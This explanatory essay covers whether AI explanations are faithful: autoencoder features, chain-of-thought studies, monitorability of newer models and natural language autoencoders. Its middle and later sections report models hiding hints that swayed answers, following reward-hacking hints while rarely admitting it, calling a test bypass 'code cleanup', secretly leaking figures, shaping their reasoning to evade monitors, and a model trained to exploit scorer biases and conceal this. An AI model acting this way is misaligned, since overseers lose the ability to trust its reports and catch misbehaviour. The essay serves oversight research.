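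The restricted autoencoders even passed a test that involved changing the model. In a statement that Paris is in France, the researchers replaced some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with the city. The restricted version scored 0.73 and the normal one 0.72. But this test trains a selector to choose which features to replace, and much of the score may come from the selector, as much of Sutter and colleagues' result came from the complex translations.

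The features were less random than these numbers make them sound. A direction that turns 37 degrees from its starting point can still move a long way toward a real concept. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score dropped to between 0.57 and 0.62. Still, they have good evidence that high scores don't guarantee the right features. They built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested on it found only 7% to 9% of the features, while reproducing 71% of the variation in the data. They present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. Researchers can use the random versions as a baseline that any new method ought to beat.

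### Text learned from human reasons

Suppose the bank trains a text generator on thousands of old letters from its loan officers. The generator receives an application and the decision, and is trained to write what the officer wrote. If a refused applicant has some debt and a flagged postcode, the generator will probably write "Your debt is too high", because officers wrote that about similar applications.

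The heat-map test would show that this generator's letters do not depend on the scoring network's weights. If the bank replaced those weights with random ones, redrawing them until the network refused the same applicant, the generator would write the same letter, because it sees only the application and the decision.

Connecting the explanation generator to the network helps only partly. Camburu's networks explained their own predictions, so the text could depend on what happened inside them. But training rewarded them for matching explanations that people had written. Like a plausibility score, this training favors faithful explanations only where the network's reasons are the ones a person would give.

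A readable explanation that is false of the model can still help someone who only wants to know whether an answer is sound, as can the explanations from Wick and Thompson's expert system. Language models also learn from the reasons people give, on a far larger scale, which is one cause to doubt their explanations of themselves.

### People who give false reasons

People also give false explanations of their own decisions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which passersby chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the stockings' position, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

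Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases infer a likely cause of their choice from shared ideas about why anyone would make it, rather than observing the actual cause. Outside observers often give the same answer. On this view, the passersby did much the same thing as the bank's text generator.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, had people explain choices they hadn't made. Participants saw photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they readily explained the choice, sometimes by pointing to details that only the face in their hand had. This is now called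 choice blindness.

These experiments don't show that people invent all their reasons, because both were designed to mislead participants. The stockings did not differ in quality, and the experimenters had swapped the photographs. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people are often right about their reasons, but credited this to good guesses rather than introspection. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, however, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can report accurately on what they are attending to while they do a task, and that errors are more likely when someone asks them afterward why they did it.

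Most human explanations in training data are justifications written after a decision. For example, an annotator decides, often instantly, that one sentence follows from another, and then writes down why. The explanation may be a good argument without describing how the annotator decided. A model that learned to imitate these explanations perfectly would therefore be copying accounts that might not be true even of their authors.

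## When a language model states its own reasons

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring network with a language model that reads each application and writes "approve" or "refuse". The bank can get written reasons by having the model reason in writing before it decides, which produces a chain of thought, or by asking it why afterward. An applicant might get the same sentence about debt either way, but that sentence could have affected the decision only if the model wrote it before deciding.

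Reasons that a language model writes before its answer can influence that answer, because the model takes in its own earlier text as it writes. If it writes "the debt is three times the income" and then "refuse", the first phrase may have helped to produce the second. An explanation requested afterwards cannot have influenced the decision. The model can still draw on activations it computed while deciding, so an accurate report is possible, but it can also write a convincing explanation without using them.

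Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, use the term "self-explanations" for chains of thought and other explanations a model gives of its own answers, such as a list of the words that mattered most. They argue that these explanations are usually plausible but not necessarily faithful, and that researchers have no agreed way to measure faithfulness.

### Carrying the one

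Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word, and it correctly wrote 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and it gives 95.

The attribution graph instead shows the two parallel paths described earlier, one giving a total near 92 and the other a last digit of 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together determine the answer without carrying a digit.

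The two accounts imply different results if someone interferes with the network. A researcher could replace "the last digit is 5" with "the last digit is 1", taken from a sum like 30 + 51, which has no carry. With the school method, the tens would come to 3 + 5 = 8 and the model would answer 81. With the parallel paths, the model would combine "near 92" with "ends in 1" and answer 91.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to add separately, because its training rewarded correct sums regardless of method and did not require the two abilities to match.

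The same words would describe the model's computation much more accurately if the model had written them before the answer. After writing "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", it could read the 1 back from its own text and add it to the 3 and the 5. The text would still leave out the internal steps behind the small sums, but it would describe the carrying accurately.

### What training rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of mostly human-written text, so it learns what explanations usually look like, including after-the-fact justifications. In a later stage, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Agarwal and colleagues point to both stages as reasons self-explanations are so convincing. The people comparing answers can tell whether an explanation is clear and its argument is sound, but they can't see the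 model's activations, so they can't reward an explanation for accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

Training for reasoning models also includes a stage that rewards correct final answers. This favors any chain of thought that leads to the right answer, even one that omits much of what influenced the model. The chain of thought may still be accurate in places, because the reward encourages the model to write down an intermediate result correctly if it will need that result later. The reward doesn't similarly encourage the model to mention that a user's remark swayed it.

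Šekrst and Geld describe the resulting mistake as treating text trained to accompany a process as a report on that process. Developers could try to train models directly to give accurate reports, but this is difficult. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behavior, the explanations misled the strongest readers.

### Whether the answer depends on the text

A model can write its chain of thought before its answer and still choose the steps to fit that answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and round down, which it couldn't compute on its own. They also told it that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied this by 5, and got 4.

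The attribution graph showed that the model got 0.8 by dividing the 4 in the user's message by the 5 it was about to multiply by. (In radians, the cosine is about 0.76, which gives 3.) On a similar problem with the square root of 0.64 in place of the cosine, the model also wrote 0.8, but the graph showed that it had calculated the root. A reader who saw only the two texts could not tell that the model had calculated the square root but not the cosine.

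Graphs like these take a lot of work, so researchers often test the chain of thought directly. Agarwal and colleagues describe two such tests by Lanham and colleagues (2023). In the first, the researchers cut off the chain of thought partway through and make the model answer immediately. If it gives the same answer after one sentence as after ten, it probably didn't need the other nine. In the second, they insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. Repeating this at different points gives a curve of how often the answer stays the same. The more often it changes, the more the model seems to rely on its text.

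Lanham and colleagues found that how much models relied on their written reasoning varied greatly between tasks, and that larger models relied on it less for most tasks. This may be because larger models can do more of the reasoning internally. A model might not need written reasoning to answer an easy question, in which case whatever it writes has no effect on the answer.

But these tests measure whether the model used the text, not whether the text is a true account. If someone changed the 0.8 in the cosine problem to 0.6, the model would probably write 3. It would pass the test because its answer depends on the number in the text, but the reader would still be wrong about how the model had found the 0.8.

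### Hints that models don't mention

The best-known experiments on chains of thought give a model a reason to change its answer and then check whether it mentions that reason. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 this way. In one version, the prompt began with solved multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. Across 13 reasoning tasks, these biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations for answers that had followed the bias, and only one mentioned it.

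The explanations usually supplied some other reason. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and wrote that a skillful footballer could certainly take a throw-in. When they swapped the two options, the model chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and wrote that throws are usually a job for goalkeepers or defenders. Either explanation might persuade someone who doesn't follow football. A reader would have to compare them to see that the model reversed its answer about the sentence while choosing the same letter.

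Those models had not been trained to reason at length. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two that had, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1:

1. They asked a multiple-choice question and recorded the answer.
2. They asked it again with a hint pointing to a different option. There were six kinds of hint, including a remark from the user, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message saying that someone had gained unauthorized access to the right answer.
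3. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option, and corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.
4. They checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged using the hint.

Claude acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. When the hint came from unauthorized access, Claude acknowledged it 41% of the time and R1 19%, so R1 was less open about the hint a supervisor would most want to know about. The chains that left out a hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't just being brief.

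More training on correct answers raised the disclosure rate at first, but the rate then leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

Much of this unfaithfulness is omission. A chain of thought that never mentions the hint may contain only true statements about chemistry, just as the passersby who never mentioned the position of the stockings may have said true things about the fabric. The text misleads the reader because it looks complete, and because the reasons it gives would not have produced that answer by themselves.

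### METR's reply

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, responded to these experiments in August 2025 with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, which objected that the hints had been too easy. A model can read that the answer is C and choose C without working anything out, so it has nothing to write down. A model that had to plan something complicated would need the text to do the planning. On this view, we should expect a chain of thought to contain whatever reasoning was too hard for the model to do without writing it down.

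To test this, METR made the hints harder, so that a model needed several steps to extract an answer from them. The models then nearly always showed those steps in their chains of thought. Even with easy hints, a detector that read the chains could usually determine whether a model had used one, including when the chain included no acknowledgment of this.

This is a good answer to anyone who concludes from the 25% figure that chains of thought are worthless, because the cases that worry safety researchers most, such as a model working out how to sabotage a project without being caught, are mostly complicated. But the argument applies less to simple influences, and many of the influences that matter to ordinary people are simple. A bank's language model might need a line of arithmetic to work out an applicant's ratio of debt to income, but it could mark the applicant down for their postcode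 without writing anything about it, because that takes no arithmetic.

The argument also depends on what a model can do in its head, which changes from one model to the next.

### A true account, or evidence about the model

Both sides can be right because they ask different questions about the model's stated reasoning. Chen and colleagues ask whether it is a true account of why the model answered as it did. METR asks whether it is useful evidence about what the model was doing, which it can be even if it is untrue.

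The applicant needs the bank's letter to give the real reason for the refusal, so that they can act on it by paying off a debt or challenging the use of postcodes. The letter has to be right about this particular decision, so a good track record on other decisions is only partly reassuring.

Inconclusive evidence is enough for someone who can investigate further. Suppose a bank's auditor notices that the bank's loan model often describes the applicant's district shortly before refusing a loan. The auditor then has good reason to rerun the same applications with different addresses, but not yet to tell any applicant that the district decided the case, since the model may have written about the district without it affecting the decision.

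The more often a model discloses what influenced its answers, the more an auditor can infer from a chain of thought that mentions no influence. If a hint influences 100 of 200 answers, and the model discloses this 25% of the time and never makes it up, 25 chains of thought will mention the hint. Of the other 175, 75 (43%) will omit a hint that influenced the answer. The auditor would have estimated 50% before reading, so they learn almost nothing from seeing no mention of a hint. If the model disclosed hints 99% of the time, only 1 of the 101 chains of thought that didn't mention a hint would be omitting one that influenced the answer.

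A chain of thought that describes cheating is strong evidence that the model cheated, however often models disclose their cheating, as long as they rarely report cheating that didn't happen. One that doesn't mention cheating is reassuring only about behavior that the model can't carry out without writing out its reasoning.

### Models that write less down

By late 2026, the best models could do much more without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is the clearest case, because OpenAI compared it in detail with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures "monitorability", which is roughly METR's notion of usefulness turned into a score. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, reads its chain of thought and answers a question about what the first model did. The question may be whether an added piece of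 information influenced the answer, as in the hint experiments, which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a programming task.

The score is the share of cheating that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of honest work that it clears, so a monitor can't do well by flagging everything. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

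Astra's chains of thought scored lower than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because they were shorter, were more often empty or nearly empty, and frequently left out information the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length.

In a couple of tests, Astra's chain of thought didn't disclose what had influenced its answers. One of these tests added a patient's opinion to a medical question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent medical rationale, much as the older models had done with hints. Oddly, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. In this test, the private reasoning did not disclose more than the public answer.

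In another test, the programming task was impossible to complete honestly. Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly wrote that it was bypassing the restriction. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, which seems fair, but Astra's descriptions show that a text can mention the right action and still describe it misleadingly.

The score isn't a pure measure of honesty, either. In one task, both models secretly leaked confidential figures, and a monitor that saw only their actions caught Astra more often because Astra was worse at hiding the figures.

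Two other measurements help explain the decline. The UK AI Security Institute tested how difficult a mathematics problem a model can solve without written reasoning, measuring difficulty by how long the problem would take a person. OpenAI and the Institute also tested how well the models follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lowercase.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
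|---|---|---|
| Length of mathematics problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Obeyed instructions about its chain of thought (OpenAI, medium-length chains) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeyed instructions about its chain of thought (UK AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |

The first row bears directly on METR's argument because a problem that takes a person 20 minutes would have been well beyond what Sol could usually do without writing, but is within Astra's range. The Institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. Even so, the trend would disappear only if the figure were a very large overestimate.

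The other rows concern a different weakness. If a model can write about anything in its chain of thought and still answer correctly, the text may have little to do with the answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, models were told to identify the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly. Sol still named a possible answer in its chain of thought.

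OpenAI had found that earlier reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought even when told that someone was monitoring them, and treated this as good news for monitoring. GPT-5.5 Thinking, two models before Astra, succeeded in only 1.7% of medium-length chains. Astra's control improved during reasoning training, which had not happened with previous models. OpenAI doesn't yet know why, but it is fairly confident that grading the chains of thought was not the cause. It has found that the improvement correlates with Astra's better ability to work without writing out its reasoning.

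OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also gives METR's argument some support, reporting no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning for one task inside ordinary text about another. A model can recall a name while thinking about a mug, but it doesn't seem able to solve a problem that needs pages of work while thinking about something else. METR's argument still holds for such problems, though there are fewer of them than there were a year ago.

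The system card reports lower scores for Astra even in tests where nobody asked it to hide anything. These tests are closer to the situation of a bank or hospital that simply reads what its model writes. OpenAI's announcement described the lower scores as a finding from tests that explicitly asked Astra to evade monitoring, which makes the decline sound more artificial than it is.

Anthropic reports a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.2, which can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also tests whether the model can control its chain of thought. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) lists this control among the model's "evasive abilities".

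If later models continue in this direction, OpenAI expects to be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehavior. It is investigating alternatives, such as monitoring a model's activations, which exist whether or not the model writes anything down.

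## Translating internal states into text, where both failures occur

Nobody can read a model's activations directly. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method for turning them into English. The public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes this as turning Claude's thoughts into text. The research paper's description is more cautious, because an NLA can produce text that is unreadable, or text that is clear but false.

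### From numbers to words and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, began with a language model whose activations they wanted to explain. They made two more copies of it, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, and trained these together by repeating the following steps:

1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation at one word and one layer. Call this list of numbers h.
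2. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe h. At one position in the prompt, h takes the place of the numbers that would normally represent a word. The verbalizer then writes a description a few short paragraphs long.
3. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces its own list of numbers, ĥ.
4. The error is the squared distance between the lists, ‖h − ĥ‖². To compute it, subtract each number in ĥ from its counterpart in h, square the differences and add them up.
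5. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error, and makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kind of description that led to a small error.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average error of the NLA) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the NLA's average error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect NLA would score 1. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

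The reconstruction error compares two lists of numbers, the original activation and the reconstructed one, so the description affects the error only through the reconstructor's output. Training therefore does not reward a description for being readable or true. If the verbalizer could repeat the word "cabbage" in patterns that let the reconstructor rebuild every activation exactly, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) would be 1.

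Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made two additions to keep the text close to ordinary English. The first is a warm start before the main training, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads many snippets of text and summarizes what a language model reading each one might be "thinking about". The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. The warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The second is a penalty during the main training that grows as the verbalizer's choice of words drifts from where it was after the warm start.

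Claude writes these summaries without access to the activations, so the verbalizer first learns to describe activations by training on Claude's guesses about what they contain.

### Garbled text with a rising score

In early experiments without the warm start, some runs began producing garbled descriptions even though FVE increased. These descriptions contained more and more information about the activations, but only the reconstructor could use it.

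Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for milder forms of this problem in the NLAs they trained with the warm start. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. If odd word choices had been carrying hidden information, these changes should have destroyed it, but FVE fell only slightly. The writing still got worse over training, and the researchers think that enough training would probably produce hidden codes.

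The warm start also strongly affects what the text claims. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) changed the summaries used to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the summaries contained only implausible statements, the finished NLA rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

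The main training did little to correct this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Zhang and Turner's finding that the share of plausible statements rose from 0.08% to 0.7% in the NLA with the implausible start and fell from 21% to 7.6% in the one with the normal start. Two NLAs can therefore score about equally well while describing the same activation quite differently.

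### False details in fluent descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked their NLAs' claims about the model's input text. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly flat throughout training. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA's output included the name of a chronicle that the text did not mention.

Such errors usually still fit the general subject of the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring words were more likely to be true. Suppose an NLA describes an activation of the bank's language model as "loan application from a Leeds plumber with £40,000 of debt". The auditor should have some confidence that the model was reading a loan application that mentioned debt, but much less that the applicant was a plumber, came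 from Leeds or owed £40,000.

In September 2026, Lek and colleagues measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the original text. To test usefulness, they had a model use the descriptions alone to answer questions about the original text, such as its topic, tense and sentiment. In another task, the model had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

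| Released NLA | Assertions unsupported or contradicted by the text | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

One example shows that a description can be informative but wrong. The source text identified Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are false, but a reader would correctly conclude that the text was revealing someone's real name.

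The descriptions contained more than the general topic. Lek and colleagues also used pairs of similar texts with different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". As training went on, the descriptions distinguished such pairs better.

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, since the description may include something the model inferred. The judge was also a language model and will have made mistakes. Even so, rates above 75% are far too high to rely on any single detail. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models, false and unsupported claims became more common as FVE rose, whereas in Anthropic's study their rates stayed flat. The two studies used different models and judges, so their results may not conflict, but neither found that better reconstruction made the text more truthful.

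### Private codes

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether the reconstructor depends on individual claims at all. The test changes one claim in a description, leaves the rest alone and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes:

grounding of a claim = score with the original description − score with that claim changed

The score is 0 for a reconstruction no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Descriptions from the released Qwen NLA scored 0.84 on average. But only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded, meaning that changing them lowered the score by more than a small threshold. Paraphrasing a whole description hardly affected the score, but masking its content words made the score drop sharply. The reconstructor seems to rely on the gist of a description and very little on any one detail.

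Dingeto points out that the 2% figure is a lower bound, because the method recovered a topic only 28% of the time in a control test where the activation did contain it. Probes, which are simple linear models that read information directly from the activation, gave a more reliable comparison. They were about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the gist. Many of the specifics were therefore probably missing from the activation, and the verbalizer supplied some anyway.

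Dingeto found a different problem in small artificial models that read stories and marketplace listings built from templates. The templates fixed every detail, so it was clear which claims were true. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed what Dingeto calls private codes, wording that is false as a person would read it but informative to the reconstructor.

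Suppose the bank's verbalizer wrote "the applicant is a dentist" whenever the postcode was flagged. The reconstructor could learn that "dentist" means a flagged postcode and rebuild the activation correctly. Changing "dentist" to "teacher" would make the reconstruction worse, so the claim would pass the grounding test. An auditor reading it would be misinformed about the applicant's job and would not learn that the postcode was flagged.

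To expose such codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbalizer's output. The original reconstructor had depended on the false wording in 53% to 89% of cases. The new one did so in only 8% to 23%, though it still depended on the true claims. In one case, the code used a detail that the model hadn't yet read when Dingeto recorded the activation, so the verbalizer couldn't have been reporting it.

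These were toy models, and nobody has shown that Anthropic's large NLAs contain private codes of this kind. But the paraphrasing test that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used probably wouldn't detect them. The reconstructor could still decode a paraphrase of the false claim, such as "The applicant works as a dentist", as a flagged postcode.

### Identifying a state without describing what it does

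Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction would be the wrong test even if every detail about the input were true. They imagine describing a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part of this description identifies the state and may be enough to reconstruct it. The second part describes what the state does, which is usually what the reader wants to know.

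If someone replaced the second part with "the model is estimating the reader's social class", the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. A false account that produced nearly the same reconstruction would score as well as the true one. In the Texas experiment, by contrast, the researchers changed the state itself and checked the model's answer, a test that could have refuted their account of what the state did.

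The bank's auditor would run into this difficulty. "The application has a flagged postcode, and the model is counting it against the applicant" and "The application has a flagged postcode, and the model is disregarding it" both identify an activation that contains the flag. Only the first can be a reason for the refusal. If the activation also contains information about how the model is using the flag, the two sentences could score differently, but nothing in the training guarantees that the true one scores higher.

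Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which is some evidence that reconstruction depends on truth. Šekrst and Geld answer that all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what a state does. Deleting a false claim that was close to the subject also did more damage than deleting an unrelated one, as we'd expect if reconstruction depends on how close the words are to the subject rather than on whether they are true.

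The argument seems right about what the reconstruction score can establish. But a description of what a state does can be true even if the score is no evidence for it, so the argument doesn't show that NLA descriptions are usually wrong. To find out whether they are, researchers have to compare them with something other than the reconstruction.

### Claims about content

The easiest claims to check are about what information an activation contains. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted the activations for single words. For example, they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", and added the one for "woman". They then gave the result to the released verbalizers, which had not been trained on such combinations. Across about 30,000 combinations, the description named the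 expected word ("queen" in this example) 80% to 87% of the time when they used the activations at the words themselves. It almost never named the subtracted word.

They also used models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. When they subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping version, the descriptions revealed the word for most of these models.

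NLAs can bring out information that a model doesn't give when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had the small model Qwen3-8B guess the native language of people who had written essays in English. With almost every phrasing of the question, it guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essays. The same was true for guessing the age of bloggers and the historical period of books.

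These results are good evidence that verbalizers read activations and don't just generate plausible text. But a description that correctly names a secret word or a native language may still be wrong about how the model uses that information.

### Changing the description to change the behavior

Steering experiments test more directly what a state does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, replaced related words such as "carrot", and gave the original and edited descriptions to the reconstructor. Then they added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation.

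When enough steering was added, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited description didn't change the rhyme in Opus, but it did in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

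In the second experiment, the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Opus almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers would be penalized, and used the difference between the original and edited descriptions to steer the model. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random direction. The edit didn't mention any particular number, so it can't have worked just by making a named number more likely.

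These experiments test whether the information named in a description can affect the output. They are fairly good evidence that NLA text has something to do with the model's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues go further and take the second result as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that adding the numbers may simply give the model the information "even numbers are penalized", much as a new sentence in the prompt would. The model would then respond to them whether the original state was a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency toward a certain answer.

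### Whether the model suspects a test

Anthropic most wants NLAs to reveal things a model doesn't write, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because of that suspicion, the test results would be misleading.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random words from each of the model's responses and had a grader look for signs of such suspicion in the NLA's descriptions. According to Anthropic, they found signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive behavior while coding, where Claude never mentioned any suspicion. They also found them on 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, but in less than 1% of real conversations on Claude's website.

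Nobody can directly observe what Claude suspects, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect it. Rewriting the test prompts to sound more realistic lowered measured suspicion or left it unchanged in all eleven tests. They also built a steering direction by comparing activations on a prompt that told the model it was being tested with activations on a similar prompt that didn't. Adding this direction increased measured suspicion in all six tests where they tried it, and subtracting it decreased it.

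Something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use, and the NLA detects it. Šekrst and Geld object that it could represent how artificial the prompt is, or the format of a benchmark, rather than a belief about being tested. The steering result makes format alone an unlikely explanation, since the test prompts stayed the same. But the steering direction came from a prompt about testing, so it might have made the model represent testing as a topic without making it believe anything about its own situation. Two of the 50 ordinary coding sessions that the grader flagged were conversations about designing tests.

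### Claims about why a model acts

An auditing experiment with a planted motive is the best test of claims about why a model does something. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because a fabricated Oxford study in its training data reported that scoring systems favor chocolate. A second model had to find the one motive behind dozens of such habits, without access to the training data. Anthropic reports that the second model succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one.

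In a typical success, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found that the NLA described this as a known bias of scoring systems. The description gave a reason for the behavior, and the researchers knew it was true because they had planted that reason.

The success rate is low, and explanations from an NLA trained at a later layer didn't mention the scoring system at all. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights held some knowledge of the fabricated study. This isn't a problem for an investigator looking for the motive, since the copy and the model learned about the study from the same data. But it leaves some doubt about whether the model's activation represented the study when the model added the chocolate, or whether the connection came only from the verbalizer's weights.

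In another case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a tool rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool. An attribution graph, which served as an independent check, supported this account.

Šekrst and Geld accept results like these but point out that independent checks are easiest to find for ordinary behavior. They are right that the cases where people most need an NLA are also the hardest to verify, since a released model with a hidden goal won't come with a planted answer to check against. A good record on planted motives would be some reason to take a description seriously in such a case, but a record of 12% to 15% is not yet good enough.

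### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues proposed changing the reconstruction task. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and the verbalizer describes it only as horizontal. This description is true and useful, since it rules out half the possibilities. But in the original task, the reconstructor has to guess one direction, and if it guesses "right", the activation points the opposite way half the time. The reconstructor's average squared error is 2, the same as without the description, so the verbalizer gets no credit for a true but partial claim.

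Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. If the noisy copy could be either "right" or "up", then "horizontal" settles the matter, and the verbalizer gets credit for it. The new method produced fewer unsupported or contradicted claims than standard training on all three models:

| Model | Standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
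| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions were about as informative as before and had fewer writing faults. But Flow-NLA mostly kept the text from getting worse after the warm start, and well over half of the claims were still unsupported or contradicted. The reward still depends on recovering numbers, so a false but informative claim can earn credit.

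Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding accuracy directly by having Claude Opus 4.8 check the NLA's claims against the text and reward the true ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. For an announcement by a Korean language program, the ordinary NLA had named two wrong universities, while the NLA trained with this reward described an "academic event or presentation announcement", which was safer but less informative. Applying the reward only briefly at the end of training made claims more accurate with much less loss of detail.

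This reward doesn't cover the claims that worry Šekrst and Geld, which are about the model's inner state. The judge is instructed neither to reward nor to penalize these claims, because it can't check them. An NLA could therefore become very reliable about the text while remaining as unreliable as before about what the model was doing with it.

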